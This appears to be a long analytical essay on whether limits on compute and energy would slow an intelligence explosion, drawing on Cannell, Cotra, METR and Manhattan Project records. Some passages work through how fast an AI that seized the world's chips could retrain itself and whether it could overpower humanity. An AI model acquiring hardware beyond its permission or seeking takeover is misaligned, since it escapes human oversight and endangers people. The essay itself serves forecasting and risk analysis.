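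People speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp finds that language models on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips use less. This comparison is generous to the models, because they are far smaller than a brain and a person who is talking is also seeing, moving and keeping a body alive. Comparing the energy used for learning is more favourable to people. A human body running at 100 watts for 25 years uses about 22 megawatt-hours, roughly what it takes to train a language model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

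The brain's clearest advantage is memory. Its synapses hold between 59 and 590 terabytes, 200 to 2,000 times as much as the largest accelerator in Olin-Ammentorp's survey, and each synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it. A chip must fetch its parameters from separate memory, which takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on them.

Cannell calculates that moving the 1e15 bits of parameters in a brain-sized network over the 3 centimetres between a graphics chip and its memory takes about 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second, roughly the pace of the brain, takes 300 kilowatts, not counting the power used for arithmetic. If 1,000 copies of the network ran together and shared each fetch, the power would fall to 300 watts per copy. A single copy would need either wires that use much less energy or, like the brain, memory built into the parts that compute.

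## If the brain were near the limit, could AI still gain a decisive lead?

Even if Cannell is right that no conventional computer could be much more energy-efficient than the brain, AI might not improve gradually after matching people. Cannell infers that it would, because its hardware would have little room left for a leap, but how much computing an AI has doesn't depend only on efficiency.

### From an efficient brain to a slow takeoff

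*Brain Efficiency* compares two possible worlds. If practical hardware could be a million times as efficient as the brain, chips would still improve about a millionfold after AI reached human level. This would take about two decades at the pace of Moore's law, but AI researchers might do it much faster. If the brain is already near the limit, human-level AI arrives only around the time chips stop improving.

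In 2023 Cannell extended the argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. "Foom" is slang for an intelligence explosion that takes AI from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. In Cannell's model, the smaller of two products limits an AI's total intelligence:

- intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules
- intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per dollar × dollars

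A sudden leap would require some of these terms to grow by orders of magnitude in days. FLOP per joule can't grow that much if the brain is near the limit, and new chips take months or years to arrive. Yudkowsky looks to nanotechnology, but Cannell thinks living cells are already about as good as practical nanomachines get, and that computers built from similar parts would take years or decades to train. Cannell also doubts that anyone will suddenly find much better software, because evolution and human researchers both arrived at neural networks.

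That leaves the chips that already exist. An AI could try to gain control of them and train a better version of itself.

### How fast could an AI retrain itself?

Cannell's 2023 estimate has four steps:

1. The world has fewer than a million high-end GPUs, the chips that train AI.
2. At 1e15 FLOP/s each, they perform about 1e26 FLOP a day, or 6e26 a week.
3. Training a human-level AI takes between 1e24 and 1e26 FLOP, based on what a brain does in its first 32 years.
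4. Each further level of ability takes ten times as much training as the one before.

If human level takes 1e26 FLOP, the next level takes 1e27, and all the GPUs in the world could not supply that much compute in a week. If human level takes only 1e24, Cannell thinks an AI might climb three levels in a week. By these figures, however, it would climb only two in that time and finish the third on about the thirteenth day.

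The world now has far more hardware. *Largest AI Data Center* (2026), an Epoch AI analysis, puts the total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. An H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so only the hardware total in the calculation needs to change.

| | 2023 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 1e21 FLOP/s | 2e22 FLOP/s |
| FLOP in a week | 6e26 | 1.2e28 |
| Levels gained in a week, if human level takes 1e26 FLOP | 0 | 2 |
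| Levels gained in a week, if human level takes 1e24 FLOP | 2 | 4 |

The bound is therefore much weaker than it was, and it keeps weakening. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, an AI could fit one more level into a week roughly every two years. Cannell expected growing hardware to shift the estimates, but added that each year without an explosion makes the rest of the world more capable and so harder to overpower.

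No AI is likely to get all of these chips. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Cannell guessed that about a tenth of GPUs could be rented at short notice. With a tenth of the 2026 total, running at full speed, the first level above a 1e26 human baseline would take about six days and the second another two months. Training would have to work well across data centres worldwide. Cannell estimated that the useful computing would otherwise fall by a factor of 10 to 100.

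The bound applies only to complete retraining. A commenter on Cannell's post expected large training runs to be rare and most progress to come from adjusting and combining existing models, which takes much less time. Cannell replied that current models acquire long-term knowledge through large runs, so these runs will stay important unless models become able to learn continuously. Another commenter expected software alone to bring a hundredfold improvement over 6 to 12 months, give or take a factor of ten. That would be too slow to count as foom but still extremely fast.

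### What a gigawatt buys

Even if chips can't become more efficient, an AI can use more of them. The brain has to run on 20 watts because a body has to feed it, cool it and carry it around. A data centre can draw a gigawatt, and at 20 watts each that would run 50 million brains. Present hardware is less efficient. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 human-level agents at about 1 kilowatt each, which comes to a million agents per gigawatt. The working figures give the same answer:

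1e9 watts × 1e12 FLOP per joule ÷ 1e15 FLOP/s per brain = 1 million.

| Assumption | Power for each brain-equivalent | Number per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware as efficient as the brain | 20 W | 50 million |
| Cannell's estimate for GPUs | 1 kW | 1 million |
| 1e12 FLOP per joule, brain at 1e13 FLOP/s | 10 W | 100 million |
| 1e12 FLOP per joule, brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | 1 kW | 1 million |
| 1e12 FLOP per joule, brain at 1e17 FLOP/s | 100 kW | 10,000 |

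The first row fully incorporates Cannell's premise by assuming that hardware never becomes more efficient than the brain, and it doesn't depend on how many FLOP/s a brain performs. Even the lowest figure in the table, 10,000, equals the staff of a large research organisation.

In 2023 Cannell objected that chipmakers could not supply a data centre with a million GPUs, which was a fair point at the time. By January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world's AI chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and buildings. Running at peak speed, the world's AI chips in March 2026 amount to about 20 million brain-equivalents, with a range of 200,000 to 2 billion.

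Energy becomes a serious limit at a larger scale. Running AI equivalent to all 8 billion human brains, at 1 kilowatt per brain, would take 8 trillion watts, about two fifths of the world's energy supply. Cannell accepts that energy does not tightly constrain early human-level AI, but thinks it would constrain a superintelligence able to overpower humanity. One participant concluded that an intelligence explosion would stall at roughly the collective intelligence of human civilisation. Someone replied that SpaceX's staff use about as much energy as the same number of fourteen-year-olds, so energy use is a poor guide to what a group can achieve. Cannell attributed the difference between those two groups to knowledge and training, which an AI could also acquire.

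Cannell's own long-run forecast offers little reassurance about the number of AI agents. *Brain Efficiency* predicts that better software and brain-like chips will eventually cut power use to about 10 watts per agent, which would let the world's near-future power supply run up to a trillion brain-scale agents.

A gigawatt can run many minds more easily than one enormous mind. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suggested to Cannell that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Another commenter estimated how much compute it might take to train one. Under the usual scaling rule, training compute grows with the square of a model's size, because a larger model also needs more data. If a human-level model needed 1e28 FLOP, one 10,000 times larger would need 1e36. At the 2026 world total of 2e22 FLOP/s, training it would take more than a million years. Better algorithms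 could change the rule, but for now the easiest way to use a lot of hardware is to run many copies of an existing model.

### Copies that share what they learn

Once a developer has trained one capable model, making the millionth copy takes little more than moving a file, whereas a million people would need decades of upbringing and education before they could do skilled work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), lists several such advantages that grow with computing power. A copy includes everything the original has learned, as well as its basic design. Its operators can pause it, restore it from a backup or move it to a better computer.

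Copies also don't sleep or take holidays. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time job takes up about 2,000 of them, so a million copies that matched people hour for hour would do the work of 4.4 million employees. Across the range for the brain, the copies running on one gigawatt would do the work of between 44,000 and 440 million employees.

Pooled learning could matter even more. People share what they know through speech and writing, which are slow and lose much of the detail. Identical AI copies can average the changes that learning makes to their parameters, so each one benefits from the experience of all the others. If a million copies each worked for a day and pooled the results, every copy could draw on about 2,700 years of experience (27 to 270,000 years across the range). The actual gain would be smaller, because many copies would learn the same things. Genewein and colleagues also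 note that watching someone else's decisions can be a poor substitute for making one's own. Identical copies would also share blind spots, and Cannell expects training costs to lead to many instances of only a few different minds.

Human history is the best evidence that a species can pull far ahead of others without more efficient hardware. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* pointed out that its arguments seem to imply that humans could never have left other animals so far behind. Human brains have the same kind of neurons as other primate brains and are only about three times larger than expected for a primate of our size. Cannell answers that the leap came from language and culture, which let knowledge build up over generations, and that such a transition happens only once.

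This answer explains the human case well but doesn't rule out a second transition. Language helped because it let people use what others had learned. Copying and pooled learning do the same for AIs, much faster and with less loss, and Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of superintelligent AIs would eventually evolve much faster than ours. We can only guess how much faster, since no group of AIs has yet built up its own culture over a long period.

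### What speed costs

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while chips run about a million times as fast, at about a billion cycles a second. *Brain Efficiency* argues that an artificial brain would need more power to take advantage of this speed. If each operation already takes close to the minimum energy, doing a thousand times as many per second takes a thousand times the power. A brain-like chip that used 10 watts at the brain's speed would use 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. A chip the size of the brain using 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the Sun.

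With a fixed supply of power, running minds faster means running fewer of them. If a mind at human speed uses 10 watts, a gigawatt could run 100 million minds at human speed, 100,000 at a thousand times human speed, or 100 at a million times. The total amount of thinking is the same in each case.

GPUs make the trade worse because they keep parameters in separate memory. Cannell's figures show how:

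1. A GPU does enough arithmetic for one brain-sized network but has less than a thousandth of the memory.
2. Holding the network therefore takes about 1,000 GPUs.
3. Each has about 100 gigabytes of memory and reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it needs a tenth of a second to read its share of the network once.
4. The network can't take more than about ten steps a second, however fast the arithmetic is.
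5. The spare arithmetic can run about 1,000 copies side by side, all sharing each fetch.

On this hardware, adding GPUs mostly increases the number of copies that can run, not the speed of each copy. A designer could spread the network over ten times as many GPUs so that each had less to read, but the GPUs would have to exchange results ten times as often, and the links between them would soon limit the speed.

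Cannell is right that memory and links matter. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) compares chips on both as well as on FLOP/s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses this measure and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of only 2.6. The memory and link bottleneck is therefore easing faster than one would expect from FLOP/s alone.

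Present models also show that smaller networks can run fast. Current hardware can run a model at 200 tokens a second, which is about 45 times as fast as a person speaks. Such models have far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, so their speed doesn't refute Cannell's point about brain-sized networks. But nobody knows whether human-level work needs a network that large.

Some work can't be divided among many minds. Each step in a long proof or a complicated design may depend on the one before, so extra people can't speed it up much. In a contest, 10,000 minds at 100 times human speed could therefore be worth more than a million at normal speed. Both groups would do the same amount of thinking, but the faster one would get through a year of such work in under four days. Faster thinking would not speed up experiments or construction.

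### Birds and planes

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, debated the inference with Cannell in 2023. Cannell asked whether Yudkowsky's fast takeoff could happen if chips had stopped improving, the brain was fully efficient, training took at least 1e24 FLOP and nobody could improve the software. Kokotajlo thought most of these assumptions were roughly correct, but still expected superintelligence within weeks of human-level AI. By superintelligence he meant AI significantly better than the best humans at every relevant intellectual task.

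Kokotajlo compared AI with flight. Planes probably still use more energy than birds to carry a kilogram a mile, and cost more per kilogram to make, but they are far more useful in war and trade. Someone who had shown in 1900 that birds were close to the limit of efficient flight would have learned little about what planes would do, because planes could use far more energy than a bird could get from food. Kokotajlo argued that the efficiency that matters for AI is how well a system can do research or take over the world with the money and computing it starts with.

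Cannell answered that this kind of efficiency depends on the more basic kinds. For example, a machine that used a billion times as much energy as a brain would never pay for itself. Kokotajlo agreed, but said a factor of a thousand would not stop anyone. Cannell put GPUs at only about a hundred times less energy-efficient than the brain, so the two largely agreed about energy.

Cannell also somewhat agreed about superintelligence, depending on the definition, but expected the most competitive training runs to take months. He thought further progress would come from deeper skill in particular fields, which might need ever larger models. He also thought runs of 1e27 FLOP would not be feasible any time soon, but hardware has since made them feasible. A twentieth of the March 2026 total could perform 1e27 FLOP in 12 days at full speed.

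Kokotajlo agreed except for one major assumption, that software had no room to improve. He expected an intelligence explosion driven mostly by software. If better algorithms can get much more capability from the same chips, the brain's efficiency doesn't set a minimum time for takeoff. Otherwise, AI can still gain a great deal by running more copies and running them faster, but acquiring the hardware takes time. Kokotajlo conceded that an efficient brain would lower the peak capability an explosion could reach and probably make progress slower.

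A decisive lead also depends on what rivals have. Cannell's premise makes it harder for a small, secret project to leap ahead, because a gigawatt project is difficult to hide from power companies and governments. It limits a large developer much less. If one reached human-level AI first and already had a million H100-equivalents, it could start running about a million brain-equivalents almost at once. Its rivals might have similar hardware, but they would not have the model unless they built or stole one.

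Rivals also could not easily catch up by buying more chips, because a shortage favours whoever already owns them. Cannell predicted that human-level AI would raise GPU prices until factories could meet demand, and Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output already appears to be growing much faster than supply.

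## How much computing does it take to automate research?

Automating research requires computing power to train a capable model, run many copies of it, and carry out the experiments they design. The best-known forecast focuses on training.

### Training requirements from biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a long draft report that tried to date the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's method has four steps:

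1. Estimate how much computing it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce that amount.
3. Estimate how much computing developers will be able and willing to buy each year.
4. Find the year in which they can afford the training run.

Nobody knew the answer to step 1, so Cotra took six guesses from biology, called anchors, and weighted them by plausibility. She gave the remaining 10 per cent of the weight to the possibility that all six were too low.

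| Anchor | What it assumes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes as much computing as a brain does while a person grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
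| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computing as all animal brains did since the first neurons | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is about 1e24 FLOP, the figure reached earlier for 30 years of a brain's work. The evolution anchor is about 1e41 FLOP. Most animals with neurons have been tiny worms, and Cotra put the computing of all nervous systems alive at any one time at about 1e25 FLOP/s, which adds up to roughly 1e41 over a billion years. (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 1e45, which doesn't match that calculation.)

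For the neural-network anchors, the training compute is

FLOP per second of experience × seconds per task × number of tasks.

Suppose a model runs at 1e15 FLOP/s and has to practise on 1e15 tasks. If each task lasts one second, training takes 1e30 FLOP. If each lasts a day, it takes about 1e35, and if each lasts a year, about 3e37. The length of the tasks therefore matters more than the uncertainty about the brain. Astral Codex Ten describes the requirement as about twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 took around 1e23 FLOP, so the central estimate of the requirement was around 1e35.

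### How the forecast has held up

Cotra's report gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a median date in the early 2050s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In its 2026 retrospective, the blog calls that median about twenty years too late but credits Cotra with predicting that progress would come from ever larger training runs.

The retrospective relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the forecast's inputs with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Spending and chip prices were close to the forecast. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra had expected to make training 1.3 times as efficient each year but which made it three times as efficient.

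Cotra had based that forecast mainly on an image recognition paper, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 program, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not measure their progress towards it directly. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019, and efficiency improves faster on hard tasks.

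Growth of 3.6 times a year would cover twelve orders of magnitude in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year would cover them in less than 12. Cotra's median was later still because she expected growth to slow. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a successor to Cotra's model, the predicted date moved to 2030.

Yudkowsky objected at the time that biology is a poor guide to what AI needs, and expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach has arrived, but that doesn't show the anchors were right. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the higher and lower anchors cancel out, which could be due to good judgement or luck.

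### What the largest training runs use

Leading developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, which was then the largest run with a public estimate. Genewein and colleagues note that the largest runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, they would reach about 3e27 FLOP by late 2026. Outside analysts have guessed from Anthropic's total supply of chips that its Mythos Preview took about 1e27 FLOP. At 1e12 FLOP per joule, a run of that size uses a gigawatt for about 12 days.

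These runs can be compared with Cotra's requirement by adjusting for better algorithms. If efficiency has tripled each year since 2020, 1e27 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to 7e29 in 2020. Some estimates of algorithmic progress are as high as sixfold a year, which would raise the equivalent to 5e31. Today's models are therefore three to five orders of magnitude short of Cotra's central figure of 1e35. If AI takes over research within the next year or two, her requirement will have been too high, at least for research. Transforming the whole economy might still take more computing.

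### What that computing buys

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. They defined a model's time horizon as how long those people take on tasks that the model completes half the time, and found that the best models at the time had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used a harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months.

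METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by at most 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

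*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models decide which experiments to run, separately from their ability to complete long tasks. On each of eight open-ended AI research problems, the model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. The budget was 40 hours on one H100 chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four experts did the same tasks, at least two on each, and the best expert attempt set the standard.

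Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less experimental computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage is real but its size is uncertain. This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Final scores have not accelerated in the same way, probably because each extra experiment adds less to a score, so a slightly better score corresponds to a large saving in computing.

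The experiments were also very small. Their budget of forty H100-hours comes to about 1.4e20 FLOP, and a single training run of 1e27 FLOP uses about 7 million times as much. Skill at choosing small experiments may not carry over to choosing experiments that occupy a whole data centre.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

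Mathematics shows what AI can do when a computer can check the answer. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. They also list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum speed-ups, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch. They describe the costs of the most demanding work as steep but give no figures for these results. The world's supply of chips still limits how much computing the results could have used. A month-long run on a tenth of all AI chips in March 2026 would have used about 5e27 FLOP, only a few times as much as training a leading model.

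Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a result that cost $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and about $1,000 in ten.

### How near is full automation?

The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for internal models and measurements from Anthropic's training runs, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (1.3 to 3 times was plausible), and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

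Kwa (2026) separately reached a compatible result from one public number. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. If the code is of equal quality, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply in response to METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert that assessment into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI, which is close to the research threshold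 as defined here. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

AI does much worse on tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between two proposals for AI safety research, over many such pairs. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and another researcher would agree about 77 per cent of the time.

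Ordinary work is also harder for models than benchmarks suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the models met the standard expected of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecast length of tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time is 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's.

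Much of this pattern comes from how developers train models. They can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but not for a good choice of research direction, whose results may take months to appear. Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI could therefore take over most of the hours in AI research while people still choose the projects. Full automation in 2027 looks possible but far from established, and it depends on whether models' judgement improves as quickly as their coding did.

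### The distance to the ceilings

The table below shows how long three amounts of computing would take if the world's entire energy supply, about 2e13 watts, powered the computers. This ignores the difficulty of building that many chips.

| Amount | AI hardware of 2026 | Best possible CMOS chip, 4-bit | Landauer limit, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading training run, 1e27 FLOP | 50 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 2 microseconds |
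| Cotra's central requirement, 1e35 FLOP | 160 years | 12 days | 3 minutes |
| Evolution anchor, 1e41 FLOP | 160 million years | 32,000 years | 5 years |

Only the evolution anchor comes close to a physical ceiling. If automating research required the anchor's 1e41 FLOP, ordinary chips could never provide it, however well engineers designed them. But the anchor assumes that nobody finds a better search method than natural selection, and models that already do a quarter of one laboratory's research required a tiny fraction of that computation. The blog Cold Takes, which popularised Cotra's method, presented it as a way to bound the date of transformative AI, not pinpoint it. Read as a bound, 1e41 FLOP is a very cautious upper limit.

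A tighter estimate allows for experiments and everything else a developer does. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and only a small part to the final training of the models it released. All the AI chips in the world in March 2026 could do about 6e29 FLOP in a year at full speed. Even if full automation took a thousand times as much, or 6e32 FLOP, the CMOS ceiling would not prevent it. The best possible CMOS chips could do that much in under two hours on the world's energy supply, or in about four years on 1 gigawatt.

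### Can thinking replace experiments?

The main objection is that research also needs experiments. A million AI researchers might produce a million ideas a day, but testing an idea about training means training a model. If the supply of chips stays the same, the researchers could spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

Economists describe this with a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu applied it to AI in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with research output Y depending on experimental computing K and research labour L:

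Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Here a is the relative importance of computing, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace computing. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing limits output, however many researchers there are. The table shows the effect of increasing labour a thousandfold while computing stays fixed, with both inputs equally important at the start.

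| σ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 | unlimited |
| 2.6 | 330 | unlimited |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the hiring and computing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When computing became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought much more of it per researcher, which gave a σ of about 2.6. Whitfill and Wu then measured computing by the number of experiments a company could afford at the scale of its largest models. Those models had grown so much that each experiment cost far more than before, and σ on this measure was close to zero.

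The two estimates have opposite implications. The higher one is the better guide if methods that work on small models also work on large ones, because researchers can then test ideas with little computing, and the lower one is better if many methods help only at full scale. Four companies over about a decade also provide very little data for estimating σ at labour levels a thousand times higher than any of them has had.

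Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's experience rules out the most pessimistic view, that σ is zero. AI made the company's research labour grow much faster than before, while its computing grew no faster than before, and the pace of progress still roughly doubled. If σ were zero, the extra labour would have achieved nothing.

A bottleneck could still appear later, as Davidson accepts. In the table, a σ of 0.5 means output can't more than double, however much labour is added. Reaching the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI would take about 5.7 times the labour if σ is 0.5, and about 2.5 times if σ is 2.6. Kwa's estimate that AI has more than doubled labour is consistent with both, so a reliable measurement of how much labour AI has added at Anthropic would help to show how close the company is to a limit. METR reported no bottleneck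 in sight, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

Better researchers also get more from each experiment. Claude Opus 5.5's result on TasteVal is equivalent to having 2.3 times as much computing for experiments, so adding skill raises K in the formula as well as L. This is a good reply to the objection if skill keeps improving and carries over to large experiments. The gain must have a limit, because even a perfect researcher needs evidence to choose between ideas that look equally good.

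Progress may also become harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They reply that a developer could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. The extra AI researchers would meet the need for more thinking, but not the need for more experiments.

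Even a severe bottleneck might not make automation safe. Davidson expects fully automated AI research to progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerates further, and doubts that society could cope with that pace.

### Experiments that wait on the physical world

More chips can't speed up every experiment. Genewein and colleagues call the need to test new concepts against physical reality the "Embodied Bottleneck". An AI may propose a law of physics or a biological mechanism in seconds, but chemical reactions take time and heavy objects can only move so fast. Simulation can't always replace physical tests, because new organisms and the weather are too complex to simulate precisely over long periods.

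The bottleneck matters most if AI has to discover new concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. People developed such concepts over centuries of observation. The recent proofs in mathematics don't show whether AI can develop them too, since a proof can build on existing concepts and needs no experiment.

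The need for physical tests slows AI research less than most fields, because AI experiments run on computers. Software could improve quickly while chip design and manufacture, which do need physical tests, improved more slowly. Genewein and colleagues also think that large groups of AIs could far exceed human abilities even if no single AI could invent new concepts.

In medicine or materials science, the threshold for automating research can't be expressed in FLOP alone. More computing doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. AI could run a hundred such trials in parallel and produce more knowledge, but the results wouldn't arrive any sooner. To save time, AI would have to choose trials that need less follow-up or predict some outcomes well enough to skip the trial.

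## How much thinking lay behind decisive advantages in the past?

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and gave the United States a weapon no other country had. Its records show how many people worked on it and where the money went, so one can estimate how much thinking the bomb took, convert that into FLOP, and judge how much sooner unlimited thinking could have produced it.

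### People and money

The Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026), and tested its first bomb in July 1945, just under three years later. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) used a personnel report to put peak employment at 125,310, in June 1944. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives about 130,000. Many more people worked on the project in total, because workers kept leaving and being replaced. Construction crews at one site turned over at 20 per cent a month. Assuming monthly turnover of about 17 per cent for the whole project, Wellerstein estimates that 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945.

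The bomb cost nearly $2 billion, a little under 1 per cent of what the country spent on the war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives this breakdown to the end of 1945, taken from an official history:

| Site or purpose | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (enriched uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
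| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | |

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on fissile material, the fuel whose atoms split in a chain reaction. One such fuel, uranium-235, makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the rest, so the plants at Oak Ridge had to separate it using a tiny difference in weight. Reactors at Hanford made the other fuel, plutonium. Each ton of uranium processed there yielded 225 grams of plutonium, according to Wellerstein's general history, *The Manhattan Project*. He calls fuel a key chokepoint in building nuclear weapons, then and now.

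### From people to FLOP

Sources give very different impressions of how many of these people were scientists and engineers. The National Park Service says "hundreds". Los Alamos had over 2,500 staff by the end of the war, including administrators. The Manhattan District, the army organisation that ran the project, had individually selected more than 3,600 scientific and technical soldiers by the time of Hiroshima, according to its official history. Many of them were technicians. *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project* (Spivey, 2025) reports that only about 29 per cent of the army's main technical unit held college degrees. Some of the soldiers worked at Los Alamos, so adding their total to the Los Alamos staff total would count them twice.

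Another way to estimate the total is from spending. Los Alamos, the research laboratory at Oak Ridge and other research together cost $171 million, or 2.3 times as much as Los Alamos alone. If the other laboratories had as many staff per dollar as Los Alamos, the project employed about 6,000 people in research. This figure includes support staff but leaves out the engineers at private companies who designed the plants, so the true number could be several thousand higher or lower.

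Take a round number of 10,000 researchers to see how the conversion works:

1. A year has about 3.2e7 seconds, so one brain-equivalent performs 3.2e22 FLOP in a year.
2. Ten thousand people working for three years put in 30,000 person-years.
3. At 3.2e22 FLOP each, that comes to about 1e27 FLOP.
4. A one-gigawatt site performs 1e21 FLOP/s on 2026 hardware, so it would need about 11 days.

The table repeats the calculation for other headcounts, assuming that everyone worked for the full three years.

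| Who counts as a thinker | People | Person-years | FLOP | Time on one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading scientists and engineers ("hundreds", taken as 500) | 500 | 1,500 | 5e25 | 13 hours |
| Everyone at Los Alamos | 2,500 | 7,500 | 2.4e26 | 3 days |
| Research staff, estimated from spending | 6,000 | 18,000 | 6e26 | 6.6 days |
| Round number used above | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1e27 | 11 days |
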